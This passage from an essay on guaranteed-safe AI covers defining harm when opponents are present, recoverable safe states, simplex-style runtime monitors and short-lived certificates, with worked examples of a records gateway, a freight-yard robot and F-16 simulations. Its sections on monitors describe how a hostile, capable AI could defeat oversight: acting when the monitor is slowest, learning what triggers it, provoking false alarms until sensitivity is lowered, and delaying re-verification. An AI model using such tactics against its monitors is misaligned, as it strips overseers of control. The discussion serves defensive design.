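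*Counterfactual harm* (2022) objects that this definition labels harmless actions as harmful, and instead compares each action with a default action. A version of this problem affects the gateway: if the default is that the records are safe, and a warning to the archive would have prevented a theft, then the verified system harmed the customers by staying silent. Beckers and colleagues reply with the example of a doctor who prescribes the usual drug to a patient who has a very rare and severe reaction to it. The doctor took the default action and still harmed the patient. Using a default action also means that a verifier must again decide what "doing nothing" means.

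Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Halpern, adopt a simplified version of the causal definition as a starting point. They say using it in a complex world model would be "to put it mildly, a challenge".

#### The verified system as an instrument

An opponent can arrange for almost anything to cause harm. Suppose it has stolen records from the archive and writes a program that publishes them as soon as the gateway serves its first order of the day. Serving an order would then cause the leak. Another opponent's program might publish them if the gateway serves no orders by noon, so that idleness would cause the leak. If Σ contains both opponents, every policy fails again.

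If the designer exempts harms that pass through another agent's free choice, as courts sometimes do, the guarantee would allow the kind of help that an opponent in need of an accomplice would look for. For example, the verified system could email the gateway's code to the opponent and not count as the cause of the theft that follows, because the opponent chose to use the code.

Comparing worst cases gives better results on both examples. The publishing programs add nothing to what the opponent could already do with stolen records, while the emailed code raises the opponent's chance of getting a record from 4% to 100%. A verifier can also require the verified system to meet the absolute limit when every other system is passive, which stops the verified system from publishing records on its own initiative. Even with this condition, the guarantee allows cases like the drone's, in which the opponent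 could certainly have done the harm itself but gets the verified system to do it.

Blame rules avoid these puzzles by judging only the verified system's conduct. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the set of driving rules behind the earlier traffic proof, a car that keeps the required gap and brakes as required is not to blame for a crash. In the earlier example, the gap was 56.5 m at 20 m/s. If a hostile truck ahead deliberately hits a barrier and stops dead, a car that follows the rules can run into it at about 14 m/s, or 50 km/h. The car's guarantee still holds, even if its passengers are badly hurt. The threat of blame, which deters a haulage company because it has to pay for the damage, doesn't deter an AI system that is willing to be blamed.

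### Keeping a way back

Another option is to guarantee less about outcomes and instead guarantee that the verified system can always still reach a safe state. A state is **recoverable** if some plan keeps the system safe from then on, whatever the model allows its surroundings to do. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends this guarantee partly because it doesn't require a full definition of harm.

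The freight-yard robot already worked this way, with a shelter as its safe state and the black-box simplex architecture to decide when to retreat. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that the backup controller doesn't have to be trustworthy. Whenever the advanced controller proposes a command, the backup proposes a sequence that starts with that command and is meant to bring the system to safety. A decision module checks whether, for every disturbance in an assumed set, the system would stay safe throughout the sequence and while the last command repeats forever.

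If the sequence passes, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the sequence it stored earlier. By induction, a safe sequence is always available however badly both controllers behave, because the system starts with one in storage and the module only replaces it with another safe one.

In simulations, the researchers used neural networks as the backup controller for groups of F-16 fighters flying towards each other. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other. Under the new architecture, the aircraft stayed at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required 1,500. With fifteen aircraft, the smallest separation was 1,500.5 feet, and the aircraft settled into a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

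One system controlled all the aircraft, though, so none of them was an opponent. The theorem does cover an opponent if the set of disturbances includes everything the opponent can do, but that set would be large. The simulated aircraft flew at 807 feet per second, and the controller chose a new strategy every two seconds. If a hostile aircraft approached head-on at the same speed, the gap would shrink by more than 3,200 feet between choices.

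Recoverability does well on some of the other tests. It needs no do-nothing baseline, and when the proof leaves no risk at each step, no risk builds up over many small steps. It doesn't help against the archive theft, because nobody can make a leaked record secret again. An opponent can also force the system into its safe state, as the parked truck kept the robot in its shelter. If the gateway serves a hospital, the opponent may want it closed. The fallback then has to be a service that is acceptable to the hospital, such as a read-only list of allergies that a few named doctors can open.

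### Monitoring the other system

Mehmood and colleagues' decision module checks the verified system's own commands. It takes the set of disturbances as given, so it wouldn't detect another system acting outside that set. A separate run-time monitor checks for that and switches to the backup when the other system departs from Σ.

The handover helps only if the backup is safe when Σ is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest verifying a self-driving car's backup under weaker assumptions about its surroundings and against a smaller specification. In effect, the verifier uses a narrow policy class Σ, which lets the main controller do useful work, and a wider class Σ⁺, which covers what the other system might do after it has broken the assumptions in Σ. The backup must be safe against everything in Σ⁺, from any state the main controller may have reached.

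The arrangement works under one condition:

detection time + handover time < time to harm

Handover includes the time the backup needs to reach safety. The time to harm is the shortest time in which anything in Σ⁺ could turn the first departure from Σ into harm. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to allow for this, which is to switch to the backup early, by a margin based on how fast the state can change and the length of a time step. The extra 20 m in the freight yard was such a margin.

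In the table, the monitor detects a speeding truck within 0.1 seconds, and the robot then takes 3 seconds to reach its shelter. The records monitor takes 1 second to detect an intruder and cut the connection.

| Departure from Σ | Time to harm | Detection plus handover | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck 80 m away drives at 25 m/s, not the assumed 20 | 3.2 s | 3.1 s | The robot escapes |
| The same truck drives at 30 m/s | 2.7 s | 3.1 s | The truck can hit the robot |
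| Intruder uses an unknown flaw to copy one record | 0.05 s | 1 s | The record is gone |
| Intruder copies a million records at 1,000 a second | 0.001 s for the first, 17 minutes for all | 1 s | About 1,000 records are gone |

As the second row shows, Σ⁺ needs its own action limit. Without an upper bound on the truck's speed, we can't tell whether the monitor is fast enough.

Monitors have a better record when the danger doesn't react to them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an automatic system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground, using a fixed backup manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up. The ground doesn't move, so engineers can calculate the time to impact. A capable AI system, however, can act within milliseconds and may choose the moment when the monitor is slowest.

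Engineers can slow the harm down. If the gateway's verified software releases at most ten records a second, the intruder in the last row gets about ten records before the monitor cuts it off. This would satisfy a specification that limits the size of a leak, but not one that allows no leak.

#### A patient opponent

The proof covers anything an opponent does inside Σ, so waiting there helps the opponent only by giving it time to prepare to leave. Without breaking an assumption, it can learn what sets off the monitor, collect passwords, or park its trucks where the robot has least room. If the model's state doesn't include these preparations, the monitor detects nothing wrong until the opponent leaves Σ and causes the harm at the same time.

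Assumptions about frequency are especially hard to monitor. In the fitted model of the gateway, attacks occur on 0.5% of days, and a single attack is consistent with that rate. Detecting a rise in the rate would take several attacks close together, but on "open" the first one succeeds 90% of the time.

An opponent can also set off false alarms, each of which puts the system into its fallback. After a few weeks, the engineers will be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive. A verifier should treat the alarm threshold as part of the verified system and require a new proof before anyone changes it.

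### Certificates for short periods

One criticism of guaranteed-safe AI is that its proofs may hold only for short periods. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that short guarantees can be very useful if the system shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. A shorter period leaves less time to produce the next proof, but limits how long the verifier relies on assumptions that become outdated, such as measured capabilities.

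Short certificates can miss harm that takes longer to arrive. In the game with two servers, the opponent needs one day to break in and another to search. If the opponent is outside on Monday morning, the risk for that day is 0, and a one-day certificate is correct. But there is a 10% chance that the opponent is inside by Tuesday morning. In that case the risk for Tuesday is 20%, and the verifier does not renew the certificate, after the break-in has already happened.

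Each certificate therefore has to prove something about both the period and the state at its end. For the two servers, it would be enough to prove that the company can disconnect both at midnight before an intruder can start searching. Mehmood and colleagues get the same effect by requiring every stored sequence to be safe forever, even though the module checks a new one at each step. Without such a condition, an opponent can do all its preparation during periods that each pass.

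An opponent can also attack the renewal process. If verification takes six hours and a certificate lasts 24, the verifier has to start by the eighteenth hour. An opponent that can delay verification, for instance by changing its behaviour so that the model needs revising, can choose when the gateway switches to its fallback. If each verification started twelve hours before the certificate expired, a delay of less than six hours wouldn't interrupt the hospital's service.
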